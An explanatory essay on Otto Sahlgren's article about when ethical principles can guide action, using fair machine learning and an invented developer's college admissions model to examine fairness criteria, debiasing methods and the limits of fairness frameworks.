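# Otto Sahlgren's "Action-guidance and AI ethics: the case of fair machine learning"

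## The article's question and the fairness tools it examines

Otto Sahlgren's *Action-guidance and AI ethics* (2024) is a philosophical article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. It examines when a person who has to apply an ethical principle can use it to work out what to do. Its test case is fair machine learning, a field that studies unfair bias in machine-learning models (programs that learn from past data to make predictions about new cases) and develops methods for finding and reducing it. Developers have many of these methods to choose from but still struggle to apply them.

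Sahlgren argues that a principle can guide a person only if its content is definite enough and the person has the knowledge and means to apply it. Sahlgren traces most of the trouble with fairness tools to a failure to meet one of these conditions. The tools leave too much unspecified, the developer lacks the data or expertise to use them, or no achievable model would meet their requirements. Sahlgren recommends more detailed frameworks and better-equipped users, but does not expect either to remove the need for judgement in particular cases.

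Sahlgren worked on algorithmic fairness as a doctoral researcher in philosophy at Tampere University in Finland, and the University of Jyväskylä lists him as a project researcher in its Department of Teacher Education. The article grew out of his *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* (2023), a short paper for the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness. That paper sketched an earlier version of the article's account, with seven conditions for guidance instead of nine.

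### The complaint that principles are too abstract

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued statements of ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that such statements could do for AI what similar principles had done for medicine. Doctors share the aim of patient health and have ethics committees, licensing boards and long-tested codes that turn broad principles into rules for daily practice. AI developers have nothing comparable. Mittelstadt writes that a commitment to make AI "fair" or to respect human dignity is "not specific enough to be action-guiding", so each developer has to decide alone what it means. This vagueness also hides disagreement, because people with incompatible ideas of fairness can sign the same statement.

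Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and called the principles useless because they are too contested to apply, are isolated in an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics, and carry no consequences for anyone who breaks them. Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, replied that this was mostly unfair, because some guidelines already break their principles down into detailed requirements and require developers to make and disclose a choice where values conflict. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, still reports much scepticism about the field, in part because it gives practitioners little guidance for their daily work.

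Sahlgren thinks that AI ethics has paid too little attention to what "action-guiding" means. Lundgren, for instance, considers a requirement workable if designers can tell whether they have satisfied it, even if the guideline gives no method for doing so. Sahlgren also wants a clear verdict, but he thinks guidance can fail in other ways too, because designers cannot obtain the facts the verdict depends on or cannot build anything that would satisfy the requirement.

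Sahlgren calls the resulting problem the action-guidance gap. It occurs when a responsible person, such as a developer or decision-maker, has an ethics framework but cannot use it to bring a system into line with the framework's principles. The definition excludes people who could apply the framework but ignore it, and companies that adopt principles for show. Much of what angers Munn, above all the lack of penalties, is therefore a different problem from the one Sahlgren sets out to explain.

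Fair machine learning is a good test because its researchers have already done much of the translation that Mittelstadt found missing, turning "fairness" into formulas and the formulas into software. If developers still cannot tell what to do, or cannot do it, then vaguely worded principles are at most part of the explanation.

### Emily's model and the criteria of fairness

Sahlgren illustrates the problems of applying fairness frameworks with an invented developer called Emily. She has to build a college admissions model that uses factors such as earlier academic performance to predict whether an applicant would succeed if admitted. She wants the model to be fair, so she consults a framework that offers a set of fairness criteria and a technique for improving a model that doesn't meet them.

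A fairness criterion is a formal condition that a model must meet to count as fair in some respect. Researchers have proposed dozens. Three letters are enough to write down the ones that matter most here:

- Y stands for the truth about the applicant: 1 for someone who would succeed at college, 0 for someone who would not.
- D stands for the model's classification: 1 for a prediction of success, 0 for a prediction of failure.
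- G stands for the applicant's group, a or b, under a protected attribute such as gender.

The expression P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) then means the probability that the model predicts success for a member of group a who would in fact fail.

In a made-up example, 100 people from group a apply, and 40 of them would succeed. The model predicts success for 50 applicants and is right about 30 of them. It therefore wrongly predicts success for 20 of the 60 who would fail, and failure for 10 of the 40 who would succeed.

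The **base rate**, written P(Y = 1 | G = a), is the share of a group that really has the predicted attribute. Here it is 40%. Emily cannot change it by adjusting her model, because it is a fact about the applicants.

**Equalized odds** requires equal error rates across groups. There are two of these rates. The false positive rate is the share of would-be failures whom the model passes, in the example 20 out of 60, or a third. The false negative rate is the share of would-be successes whom it turns down, 10 out of 40, or a quarter. A model meets the criterion when both rates are the same in group b as in group a:

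P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

**Predictive parity**, in standard usage, requires that a positive prediction be equally likely to be correct in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

In the example, 30 of the 50 positive predictions for group a are correct, so predictive parity requires that 60% of the positive predictions for group b be correct too. This condition swaps the positions of Y and D in the conditional probability used for equalized odds. Equalized odds compares how the model treats applicants given what is true of them, which a capable applicant at risk of rejection would care about, while predictive parity compares how far an admissions officer can trust a given prediction.

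Sahlgren departs from the standard definition of predictive parity by describing it as equal true positive rates, with the formula P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). The field usually calls this condition equal opportunity. Any model that meets equalized odds also meets this condition, because a group's true positive rate is 1 minus its false negative rate. The conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity that the article goes on to discuss therefore exists only under the standard definition.

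**Fairness through awareness** compares individuals where the other two criteria compare groups. It requires that a model classify similar people similarly. The user first decides which features are relevant to the decision, then builds a measure of similarity from them, then checks whether the model gives similar predictions to people who come out as similar. In Sahlgren's medical example, patients with similar symptoms should receive similar diagnoses whatever their race or gender. He gives no formula, since the exact form depends on the measure of similarity, but a common version reads:

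δ(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two applicants, M(x) is the model's prediction for x, d is the distance between the applicants in relevant respects, and δ is the distance between their predictions. The closer two applicants are, the less their predictions may differ. For Emily, this would mean two people with nearly the same school record get nearly the same predicted chance of success. What the condition requires depends on d, which Emily has to find or construct herself.

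### From a criterion to a changed model

A fairness criterion is either met or not, so Emily needs a fairness metric to measure how far her model falls short of it. For equalized odds, she could take the difference between the two groups' false positive rates and the difference between their false negative rates, where zero means the rates are equal. If her model wrongly passes a third of the would-be failures in group a and a fifth of those in group b, the difference in false positive rates is about 13 percentage points.

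When the metric reveals bias, she turns to a debiasing technique, and she can intervene at three points:

- Pre-processing techniques change the training data before the model learns from them, for example by giving extra weight to records from a group with few of them.
- In-processing techniques change the learning algorithm itself. A developer might add a penalty for unequal error rates, so that the model learns to keep them close while it learns to predict.
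- Post-processing techniques leave the trained model alone and adjust its outputs, for instance through a separate pass mark for each group.

Whichever of these methods Emily uses, she is looking for the best-performing model among those that satisfy the metric. In optimisation terms, she maximises performance subject to a fairness constraint, so Sahlgren refers to an unconstrained model before debiasing and a constrained one after it.

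Sahlgren calls the combination of criteria, metrics and debiasing methods a fair ML framework, and frameworks can differ in any of these parts. Software toolkits package the parts as ready-made code. He mentions IBM's AI Fairness 360, the University of Chicago's Aequitas, Google's What-If Tool and Microsoft's Fairlearn. With a toolkit, Emily doesn't have to program each metric from scratch, but she still has to decide which of its metrics her admissions model should satisfy.

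### What the model ought to be and what Emily ought to do

Sahlgren explains how a formal fairness criterion can guide action by reading it as the source of two norms. An "ought-to-be" norm describes what a model should be like to count as fair. Under equalized odds, for example, it should have equal error rates across the relevant groups. An "ought-to-do" norm sets out the matching obligation of the person in charge, so Emily should make sure that her model has equal error rates. The metric measures how far the model is from satisfying the first norm, and debiasing is her main means of complying with the second.

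An admissions model with unequal error rates falls short of the ought-to-be norm regardless of who built it or what they knew. But whether Emily has failed in a duty depends on whether the criterion applies to her project and whether she had any way of meeting it. An account of guidance therefore needs conditions on the user as well as on the framework, because a criterion can correctly describe a fair model even when the user can do nothing to make her own model meet it.

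### Questions the article leaves out

Emily could follow her framework exactly and still help run an unjust admissions system. Sahlgren leaves this possibility open because he treats whether a principle is true as separate from whether people can use it. Even a sound principle may be impossible to apply. He therefore sets aside whether applying a framework correctly is necessary or sufficient for acting in line with fairness, equality or justice. He focuses on "model fairness" in a narrow, technical sense and leaves out fairness in the wider social setting, including how the college uses the predictions and who gets as far as applying. He looks for problems that most toolkits share rather than comparing particular ones.

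In the workshop paper, Sahlgren had used a stricter test. He counted a metric as action-guiding only if a person could use it to work out how to comply with the underlying principle of fairness, and he concluded that a purely formal metric fails this test unless it comes with a substantive view of what fairness is. The article mainly tests whether the user can apply the framework as the framework itself requires. This is easier to check, and it lets Sahlgren diagnose practical failures without first settling which theory of fairness is right. But a developer can pass this test with a framework that gets fairness wrong.

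Other writers put the excluded questions first. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines when a given fairness metric is appropriate at all, and the moral implications of satisfying one by post-processing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misguided, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection with what happens to people. He would judge such systems within the organisations and political settings that use them. If he is right, closing the action-guidance gap would give Emily clear instructions for reaching a target of doubtful worth. Sahlgren's explanation of why she gets stuck could still be correct, but a better fairness framework would do little for the applicants.

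## When a principle can guide action

Sahlgren takes his conditions from a debate about whether moral and political theories are useful to the people who have to act on them. He relies most on the political theorist Richard North, who defends theories of justice against "realist" critics in *Principles as Guides* (2016). These critics object that a theory like John Rawls's assumes everyone complies with justice, so it cannot help in real politics, where many people don't. North replies that a person can usually use a principle to decide what to do even when others refuse to do their part.

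His example is a voter called Amy, who faces a referendum on whether political parties should receive public funding or unlimited private donations. She consults Rawls's first principle, which requires political institutions to secure equal basic liberties for every citizen, including a fair chance of political influence. On Rawls's view, public funding meets this requirement but unlimited donations do not. If Amy wants to act justly, she can work out which vote the principle permits. North calls a principle that people can use in this way a decision-making procedure.

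### Guidance, obedience and truth

Most of the philosophers Sahlgren follows define guidance as successfully offering direction, whether or not anyone follows it. Suppose a hospital forbids surgery without the patient's consent. A doctor who works out that the rule forbids an operation but operates anyway has received guidance and ignored it. If the doctor instead cancels the operation because of a power cut, they have complied with the rule without being guided by it.

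Sahlgren also quotes a definition that fits this badly. It says that a theory guides an agent when she does what it requires "because she correctly recognizes" that the theory requires it. Taken literally, it implies that the rule never guided the disobedient doctor, since she did not do what it required. The two definitions are compatible only if the second describes what happens when somebody accepts the offer. Sahlgren probably intends this, because his conditions concern whether a person can use a principle, not whether she obeys it.

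A principle's usability also differs from its truth. A person can follow a clear principle to a morally wrong act, or do the right thing with no principle in mind. Sahlgren draws on Pamela Robinson's *Action Guidance and AI Alignment* (2023) for this distinction, and cites it as an exception to the neglect of action-guidance in AI ethics. Robinson points out that principles that guide equally well, or don't guide at all, can differ in how well they capture what morality requires. "Operate whenever surgery would save a life" and "never operate on a competent patient who refuses" are about equally easy to follow, but they conflict when a competent patient refuses life-saving surgery, so at least one of them is wrong about that case.

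Guidance can fail because of the principle, the person applying it, or both. Sahlgren calls this the **Dual Requirement Thesis**. He finds one half of it in the philosopher Holly Smith's work on using moral principles to make decisions. Smith observes that a principle may have defects that prevent its use, and that several principles may be defective together even if each is usable alone. The other half comes from North, who requires that citizens be able to derive a prescription from a principle and comply with it.

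### Direct and indirect guidance

Sahlgren's main example is a doctor whose dying patient does not consent to life-saving surgery. The doctor wants to know whether operating is permissible, impermissible or obligatory (its deontic status).

Suppose she consults principles under which the duty to respect a patient's autonomy overrides beneficence, the duty to do the patient good. She can conclude that surgery is impermissible. This is **direct guidance**, because it settles the moral status of an act she could perform now.

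Suppose instead that her principles state only that, in ideal circumstances, a doctor fulfils both duties. She cannot do that while the patient refuses. The principles still describe the best outcome, and they might lead her to explain the operation again to seek his consent, but they do not settle whether she may operate without it. Sahlgren calls this **indirect guidance**. Whether a principle guides action directly or indirectly depends partly on what is feasible. If the patient consented, the same principles would directly require the operation.

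Political philosophers have often given ideals this second role. Wiens (2014) describes a common view that ideals are targets people should aim for, if only in small steps. North finds the same view in Rawls, who thought a picture of the just society gives citizens a long-term aim and helps them see which injustices are most urgent. North considers this inadequate, since citizens also want to know what they ought to do here and now. He attributes the problem to a mistake about what a theory of justice is for. He argues that its main task is to explain what makes institutions just or unjust, and that a description of the perfect society is only a by-product. Sahlgren keeps both kinds of guidance, so for him a principle that doesn't settle today's decision may still be of some use.

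### What the principle has to contain

Five of Sahlgren's nine conditions concern the principle's content.

**Explanation** requires a principle to identify what makes an act right or wrong, so that people know what to look for. "Operate only with informed consent" meets this condition because it identifies the patient's consent as what the doctor should look for. "Operate only when it is right to do so" fails because it doesn't identify what makes operating right.

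**Consistency** requires the same verdict in cases with the same relevant features. If two patients understand the same operation equally well and both refuse it, a principle that makes consent decisive cannot permit surgery on one and forbid it on the other.

**Determinacy** requires that a principle give each act a single deontic status. North's example of a principle that fails this requirement is that political institutions should treat everyone with equal respect. Unless its supporters explain what respect involves, they can present almost any institution as satisfying it. Sahlgren adds a distinction from Naima Chahboun's *Ideal Theory and Action-Guidance* (2019). A principle has *empirical determinacy* if applying it to the facts of a case produces a definite verdict. A theory with more than one principle also needs *normative determinacy*, meaning it settles whether and when one principle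 overrides another.

A medical code might be precise enough to establish that surgery would violate the patient's autonomy and that withholding it would violate beneficence, but not rank the two duties. The doctor would then know what was at stake but not what to do. A priority rule would solve her problem. If the code's drafters think the two duties are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for weighing them, they have to state that and specify when it holds. North treats such clashes as failures of consistency, so the two accounts classify the same problems differently.

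**Scope**, the range of cases a principle covers, must be clearly stated and neither too narrow nor too broad. A rule written only for appendix operations is easy to make precise, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patient needs heart surgery. In Sahlgren's own example, no one should expect medical ethics to settle questions about romantic relationships.

Sahlgren departs furthest from North on **Coherence**. North requires a principle to recommend a coherent course of action. He mentions an objection to act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The objection is that this view requires a senseless comparison between the consequences of acts that nobody has yet performed. Sahlgren instead requires a principle's prescriptions to fit the empirical facts. A rule that required a lone surgeon to operate in two cities at once would fail this condition.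 Sahlgren also counts considerably overdemanding prescriptions as violations, which makes Coherence depend partly on what people can manage and brings it close to the last of the conditions on the agent.

### What the agent has to know and be able to do

The other four conditions concern the person applying the principle.

**Constituency** requires an agent to know, or be able to find out, whether and when a principle applies to her. A hospital's code may bind a visiting surgeon, but it cannot guide her until she learns that it covers visitors.

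**Comprehension** requires an agent to have beliefs from which she can derive a prescription. The doctor has to understand what counts as informed consent under her principle and whether a patient who cries "Please, doctor, save me!" has given it.

**Correctness** requires those beliefs to be true. A doctor may understand what informed consent is and still wrongly believe that this patient has given it.

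**Ability** covers whatever else she needs to apply the principle and comply with it. To judge whether a patient is of sound mind and aware of the risks, the doctor needs certain powers of perception and reasoning, and perhaps diagnostic tools and enough time.

Sahlgren softens most of these conditions. An agent who lacks the required knowledge or ability can still meet them if we can reasonably expect her to acquire it. A surgeon who could learn about the hospital's code from one phone call can't complain that it gave her no guidance. Deciding whether guidance has failed therefore involves a moral judgement about how much effort and competence people owe.

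Sahlgren connects Coherence, Comprehension and Ability with the maxim that "ought implies can", which holds that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A principle that demands unattainable knowledge is not usable, at least as direct guidance. But a principle that demands only what people already know and can do may be too lenient. A consent rule written for doctors who never talk to their patients would be easy to follow, but it would excuse them from learning something they ought to learn. Political theorists call a principle of justice "concessive" when it lowers the demands of justice to match the expected behaviour of people who do not comply.

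Where the line falls between the two groups of conditions also depends on the agent. An experienced doctor may be able to apply a principle of informed consent without a definition of the term, while a student cannot. We could say that the principle is underspecified or that the student lacks training, and either a more detailed rule or a better course would help. Sahlgren allowed for some of this in his workshop paper, where he expected developers and subject experts to need different amounts and types of information. The Dual Requirement Thesis is a useful reminder to check both the principle and the agent for faults, but it does not always settle which one to fix.

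### From seven conditions to nine

The 2024 article lists more conditions than the 2023 paper because it divides one of them, Affordances, into Comprehension, Correctness and Ability. Affordances required the agent to have the beliefs, skills and resources to apply a principle correctly. The other conditions, Constituency and the five on content, are the same in both versions. In the 2023 version, the doctor who does not know what consent is, the doctor who is mistaken about whether she has it, and the doctor with no time to ask would all have failed Affordances. Each needs a different remedy, so the longer list is better for diagnosing the problem.

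The change in logical form matters more. The workshop paper defined its stricter test, whether a person can use a metric to comply with the principle behind it, with an *if and only if* statement, so it gave both necessary and sufficient conditions for guidance. The 2024 article gives only necessary conditions, and Sahlgren allows that the list he derives from them for fairness frameworks may be incomplete. An unmet condition is therefore enough to explain why direct guidance failed, but meeting all nine does not prove that a framework can guide action. This suits an article that mainly diagnoses failures, but a company that wanted to certify its ethics framework as usable would need more than this list.

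### Does Explanation bring truth back in?

Sahlgren separates whether a principle can guide action from whether it is true, but he also makes Explanation a necessary condition of guidance. To support Explanation, he quotes North's claim that a principle must *correctly* specify what makes institutions just or unjust, or it will fail to guide people's reasoning "in a way that is consistent with what justice requires". If a principle must be correct to guide action, then guidance depends on truth, and Sahlgren has contradicted himself.

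North faces a version of the same difficulty. He holds that a theory of justice is action-guiding only when its principles are correct, but he also grants that we can easily imagine a principle that guides action and is wrong about justice. He responds by distinguishing guidance in general from "the right kind of guidance", which a theory of justice ought to give. He then assumes that the principle is correct and asks what else it needs. North can therefore require truth without making it part of usability. Sahlgren cannot simply borrow that requirement, because he wants an account of usability that leaves open which principles are true.

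His best reply is that Explanation requires a principle to state its own grounds for judging, whether or not they are the right ones. The workshop paper supports this reading, since it required a metric to track the properties that make a model unfair *according to the principle* behind the metric. A metric could then fail by misrepresenting its principle, but not merely because the principle was false. The article's version for fairness frameworks also refers to the framework's own target principles.

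Read this way, the condition is consistent with the rest of the account but weaker than its name suggests. A doctor can easily follow the rule "operate only if the ethics committee approves". The rule gives her a feature to look for, the committee's approval, without explaining why that approval makes surgery right. If the rule can guide her, as it seems it can, then guidance requires a recognisable test but not an explanation in the ordinary sense.

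### Can someone with false beliefs be guided?

Correctness is open to a similar challenge. Suppose a doctor accepts the consent rule, sees a signed form, concludes that she may operate, and does so. The form is an undetectable forgery. She used the rule to reach her decision, and her reasoning was sound. It seems odd to say that the rule gave her no guidance, especially since her experience was exactly the same as that of a doctor with a genuine form.

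The deceived doctor's position differs from that of someone who knows that she lacks a crucial fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor called Jill, who can give her patient a safe drug or one of two others. One of those would cure him and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. Jill cannot derive a choice from the instruction to prescribe whatever will in fact have the best result. The deceived doctor does derive a choice, but it is the wrong one, so she breaks the rule without knowing it.

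Correctness can be defended on the ground that people consult a principle to find out what it requires, and the deceived doctor has not found out. She used the rule in deliberating but did not arrive at an act it permits. This sense of guidance is more useful for Sahlgren's purposes, since he wants to know whether people can make a system comply with a principle, and a confident mistake leaves the system non-compliant. However, it makes guidance depend partly on luck. Sahlgren does not qualify Correctness with a clause about what we can reasonably expect, so the doctor fails the condition even though she did everything anyone could ask of her.

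How harsh this is depends on what the principle is about. If it forbids surgery unless the patient *has consented*, the forged form leads her to violate it. If it forbids surgery unless *the available evidence shows* that he has consented, she complies, and her belief about the evidence is true. Philosophers disagree about which kind of principle states our duties. Objectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, while perspectivists hold that it depends only on the facts available to her. In *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* (2019), Fox argues for perspectivism from the claim that a normative theory can at least sometimes correctly guide action, which he thinks would be impossible if objectivism were true. On his account, correct guidance involves correct practical reasoning.

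Sahlgren takes no side in this dispute. His account seems to allow a principle about the facts to guide anyone who happens to have those facts right, but Fox would deny this. The dispute matters for fairness criteria because a condition such as equalized odds concerns a model's actual error rates, so a developer with misleading data is in the same position as the doctor with the forged form.

### Can judgements of right and wrong guide at all?

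All of this assumes that judging an act right or wrong is the sort of thing that can guide people. Sharadin and van Someren Greve (2021), in *Is Deontic Evaluation Capable of Doing What It Is For?*, question the assumption. They start from a common pattern of argument:

1. The function of judgements of right and wrong is to guide action.
2. If such judgements had a certain feature, they could not guide action.
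3. So they do not have that feature.

Holly Smith, for instance, has argued in this way that no act can be both right and wrong, because a judgement that it was both could not guide people's actions. Sharadin and van Someren Greve accept both premises for the sake of argument but deny that the conclusion follows. It would follow only if these judgements can in fact guide action. Otherwise we might just as well conclude that they have the disabling feature and cannot serve their purpose.

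They examine four attempts to fill this gap and reject them all. One appeals to the apparent truism that thinking an act right tends to motivate people to choose it. They reply that the word "guide" shifts its meaning here, because the truism is obviously true only in a sense that does not supply the guidance the larger argument needs. They conclude that we have no good reason to accept that guidance is possible, though they do not claim to have shown that it is impossible. They apply this conclusion even to a modest version of the claim, limited to people who meet certain conditions of knowledge. Sahlgren also places conditions of this kind on the agent.

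Fischer (2023), in *Actual Guidance Is Enough*, answers that their notion of actual guidance is too loose. On that notion, a person would be guided by the judgement that an act is both right and wrong, even though this doesn't help her decide. He proposes that a judgement guides someone about an act if and only if it changes how she sees the relative weight of the act's pros and cons. Judgements of right and wrong can clearly do that. The sceptical argument depends on there being no such way to understand guidance, so Fischer concludes that it fails.

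Fischer's proposal makes it plausible that moral judgements sometimes guide action, but it has an awkward consequence. If a doctor consults the code and it confirms what she already thought, her view of the pros and cons may not change. Fischer would then have to say that the code's verdict did not guide her. His sense of guidance is also weaker than Sahlgren's, because it includes the doctor with the forged form, whose belief that surgery was permissible affected how she weighed the decision.

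Sahlgren's diagnosis requires only that principles guide some people some of the time. If they never did, unmet conditions for guidance could not explain why a developer is stuck with one framework when she could have used another. The diagnosis does not depend on the argument that Sharadin and van Someren Greve attack, which infers that a principle is false because it is unusable. Sahlgren never makes that inference, and his separation of guidance from truth rules it out.

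## What fairness frameworks leave unsaid and what their users lack

Sahlgren turns his nine conditions into requirements for fairness frameworks and the people who use them. When he checks Emily's admissions project against these requirements, he finds choices her framework leaves open and facts she may be unable to find out.

### Which applicants to compare

To explain why a model is fair or unfair, a framework must identify the properties that make it so. Its fairness criteria do this only in part. Suppose Emily's framework prescribes fairness through awareness, which requires similar predictions for similar applicants. Two applicants have the same grades, but one went to a school that offered no advanced courses. If Emily measures similarity by grades alone, the model should treat them alike. If she judges grades against what each school offered, the applicant from that school looks stronger.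 The formula works equally well with either measure. Sahlgren cites the philosopher Will Fleisher, who objects that users must decide what fairness requires before they can measure similarity, but this is what Emily hoped to learn from the framework.

Equalized odds needs no measure of similarity, but Emily has to choose which groups to compare. A model can have equal error rates for men and women but unequal ones for ethnic groups. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, criticise fairness metrics for treating the usual protected groups as the only ones that matter. An employee can fairly complain if their weight or height affects a performance appraisal when it has no bearing on the job, but a metric that compares only races and sexes won't detect that effect.

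Even a shared ideal doesn't determine which metric to use. Suppose everyone agrees that membership of a protected group should make no difference to the outcome. One developer might require predictions to be statistically independent of group membership, while another might require group membership to have a negligible causal effect on them. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that metrics based on the same ideal can lead to different verdicts on the same case. The causal metric also requires an accurate model of how the data were generated, which Emily may not have.

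These open choices undermine Consistency, which requires identical evaluations of identical models. Two developers who follow the same framework but measure similarity differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A developer could also pick a measure because her model passes it, a form of "fairness-washing".

Sahlgren doesn't expect a framework to list every relevant feature, since we can expect a competent adult to work some of them out. But he thinks formal criteria alone are too thin to guide action even indirectly, and he asks for fuller verbal explanations and guidelines for particular domains. For example, a guideline for admissions could specify whether to adjust applicants' grades for what their schools offer.

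### Whether the problem is Emily's to fix

Scope requires a framework to state where its criteria apply, and Constituency requires Emily to know, or be able to find out, whether they apply to her model. Sahlgren thinks current frameworks often meet neither requirement. Most explain which criteria and debiasing techniques to apply but not who has a duty to apply them.

In Sahlgren's example, Emily's model slightly favours applicants from higher social classes and may therefore reproduce existing inequalities in access to college. She could adjust it to improve the chances of disadvantaged applicants, or let it select the most qualified. The right choice depends on whether the law requires the college to promote equality between classes and on what the college owes to qualified applicants from richer families. It also depends on what other colleges, local politicians and the state ought to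 do, and on whether changing the model would achieve more than changing policy.

Fazelpour and Lipton attribute this neglect of responsibility to the field's method. Researchers adjust a model to bring it closer to an ideal of fairness, but they rarely ask what caused the difference or who should correct it. If the class gap exists because poorer schools can't find enough teachers, the developer of an admissions model may be the wrong person to close it.

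Sahlgren recommends that frameworks define their scope and make it easy to find. He acknowledges that their creators would then have to take a position on difficult questions of responsibility. The makers of a general-purpose toolkit would struggle to do this, because Emily's duties depend on her country's laws and her college's obligations. A regulator or the college itself could write a more useful statement of scope.

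### Three models and no limit

To be determinate, a framework must indicate whether each model is permissible and rank the models accordingly. Suppose Emily has built three candidate models. Each has equal false negative rates across groups, so they depart from equalized odds only in their false positive rates.

| Model | Gap in false positive rates | Accuracy | With a limit of 5 points | With a limit of 8 points |
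|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 78% | permitted | permitted |
| B | 6 points | 82% | forbidden | permitted |
| C | 11 points | 85% | forbidden | forbidden |

The metric ranks A as the fairest and C as the least fair. But unless the framework sets a limit, Emily cannot tell which models she may use. In Sahlgren's terms, the framework is empirically indeterminate. A limit of 5 points solves the problem, because only model A passes.

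A limit of 8 points permits both A and B, so Emily faces a trade-off. For every 1,000 applicants, B makes 40 more correct predictions than A, but its gap is three times as large. If the framework has no rule for weighing fairness against accuracy, it is normatively indeterminate.

In the workshop paper, Sahlgren suggests giving a fairness objective absolute priority over other goals such as accuracy. This rule also needs more detail. If the objective is to make the gap as small as possible, Emily must choose A. If it is only to stay within the limit, both models achieve it, so she must choose B because it is more accurate. Debiasing usually aims for the best-performing model within the constraint, and this also leads to B.

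Fairness criteria can conflict too. Sahlgren distinguishes simple frameworks, which contain one fairness criterion, from complex ones, which contain several. Suppose a fair model must satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but Emily's simple framework includes only equalized odds. The framework can still guide her, but it is an incomplete account of fairness, and its creators should add the missing criterion. They then need a rule for cases where the two criteria conflict. Sahlgren offers three possibilities: a fixed order of priority, an order that varies with the model's use, or an instruction to decide after consulting the people affected.

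### Is a clear rule enough?

A bad rule can easily be determinate. If a framework's creators chose the 5-point limit arbitrarily, Emily would still know exactly which model to use. They could also drop the limit and tell her to minimise the gap, which Sahlgren notes would remove the empirical indeterminacy. But a model that rejects every applicant has no gap, because in both groups it wrongly passes nobody and wrongly rejects every capable applicant. Without an accuracy requirement, the rule would favour this useless model over A.

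Sahlgren can reply that he describes what makes a rule usable and leaves its justification to a theory of fairness. He calls a numerical threshold "somewhat blunt" and admits that setting one raises delicate moral questions. This reply is consistent with the rest of his account, but it limits what a threshold achieves. Somebody still has to decide how much unfairness is tolerable, and Emily can't see that decision if she is given only a number. If the framework gave reasons for its limit, she could at least notice when they don't fit her case.

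The instruction to consult stakeholders has the opposite weakness. Emily learns that she should talk to applicants, but they may disagree. A capable applicant who expects the more accurate model to recognise her ability may prefer B, while someone from the group with the lower false positive rate may prefer A. If Emily must then decide for herself, she still doesn't know which model to choose. The framework could avoid this by naming a panel and letting it decide by majority vote. It could also count any model chosen after proper consultation as permissible, which would make both A and B acceptable. Sahlgren's version does neither, so it seems not to meet his own Determinacy requirement.

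### When a measured gap justifies action

A fixed limit also makes no allowance for error in the measured gap. Suppose Emily's test data include only 50 would-be failures from group b. Each person's prediction can then change that group's false positive rate by 2 points, so three people could account for model B's 6-point gap.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, address this problem with a method they call Statistical Actionability. It uses the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. It then recommends mitigating the bias, collecting more data, monitoring the model or taking no action for now.

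In simulations, a rule based only on the measured gap raised false alarms in 37% of cases where no action was needed and missed 16% of the biases that needed action. Statistical Actionability cut these rates to about 4% and 5%. Fan and Wang also applied both rules to 38 audits of standard benchmark data. The simple rule recommended mitigation in 32 of them, while Statistical Actionability recommended it in only 8. In 20 audits, the recommendation changed from mitigation to collecting more data.

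The method did worst where serious bias was very rare. In that setting, the version that Fan and Wang had calibrated in advance waited too long for evidence and, by their measure, caused 54.5% more harm from wrong decisions than the best rule. They also have no results from deployed systems, and the benchmark audits have no correct answers to compare with the recommendations.

For Emily, the method would help most with Correctness, because it would show her when she doesn't yet know the true gap. It helps less with Determinacy. Someone must still choose the threshold and decide how bad a missed bias is compared with a false alarm, as Fan and Wang accept. The advice to "collect more data" also doesn't settle whether the college may use the model in the meantime.

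### Facts that Emily cannot get

Comprehension and Correctness require Emily to have, or be able to get, accurate information about whatever the framework tells her to measure. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, she needs to know each applicant's ethnicity. Data protection law or the college's policies may prevent her from getting this information, and existing records may be incomplete or inconsistent.

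Emily also needs to know who would have succeeded. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the college admitted 50 of the 100 applicants from group a based on the model's predictions. After a few years, it knows that 30 of them succeeded and 20 failed, but not that 10 of the 50 rejected applicants would also have succeeded. Emily can therefore calculate that 60% of the positive predictions were correct, which is what she needs for predictive parity in the standard sense, but she cannot calculate either of the error rates in equalized odds, because each is a share of a total that includes rejected applicants.

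Sahlgren recognises that wrongful rejections are hard to estimate, but he suggests Emily might be able to estimate true positive rates from the records of admitted students. This is a mistake, because she cannot know the true positive rate without knowing the false negative rate. Those records would let her estimate only the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. A developer in Emily's position might well choose predictive parity because she can calculate it, whether or not it is the better account of fairness.

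Expertise is also often scarce. If Emily knows little about education, she may not realise that grades from different schools aren't comparable. Sahlgren mentions new methods for evaluating fairness with missing data, but he thinks technology alone cannot make up for a lack of expertise or resources. He recommends training and guidance for particular domains, along with legal and organisational changes that give developers access to accurate test data.

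### What practitioners report

Sahlgren's main evidence about developers' difficulties includes *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), for which Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams and surveyed 267 more. Fairness methods typically required demographic data about individuals, but teams often had only coarser information and struggled to foresee which groups their product might treat unfairly. Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection as the most important place to intervene, while researchers had mostly worked on debiasing methods and taken the training data as given.

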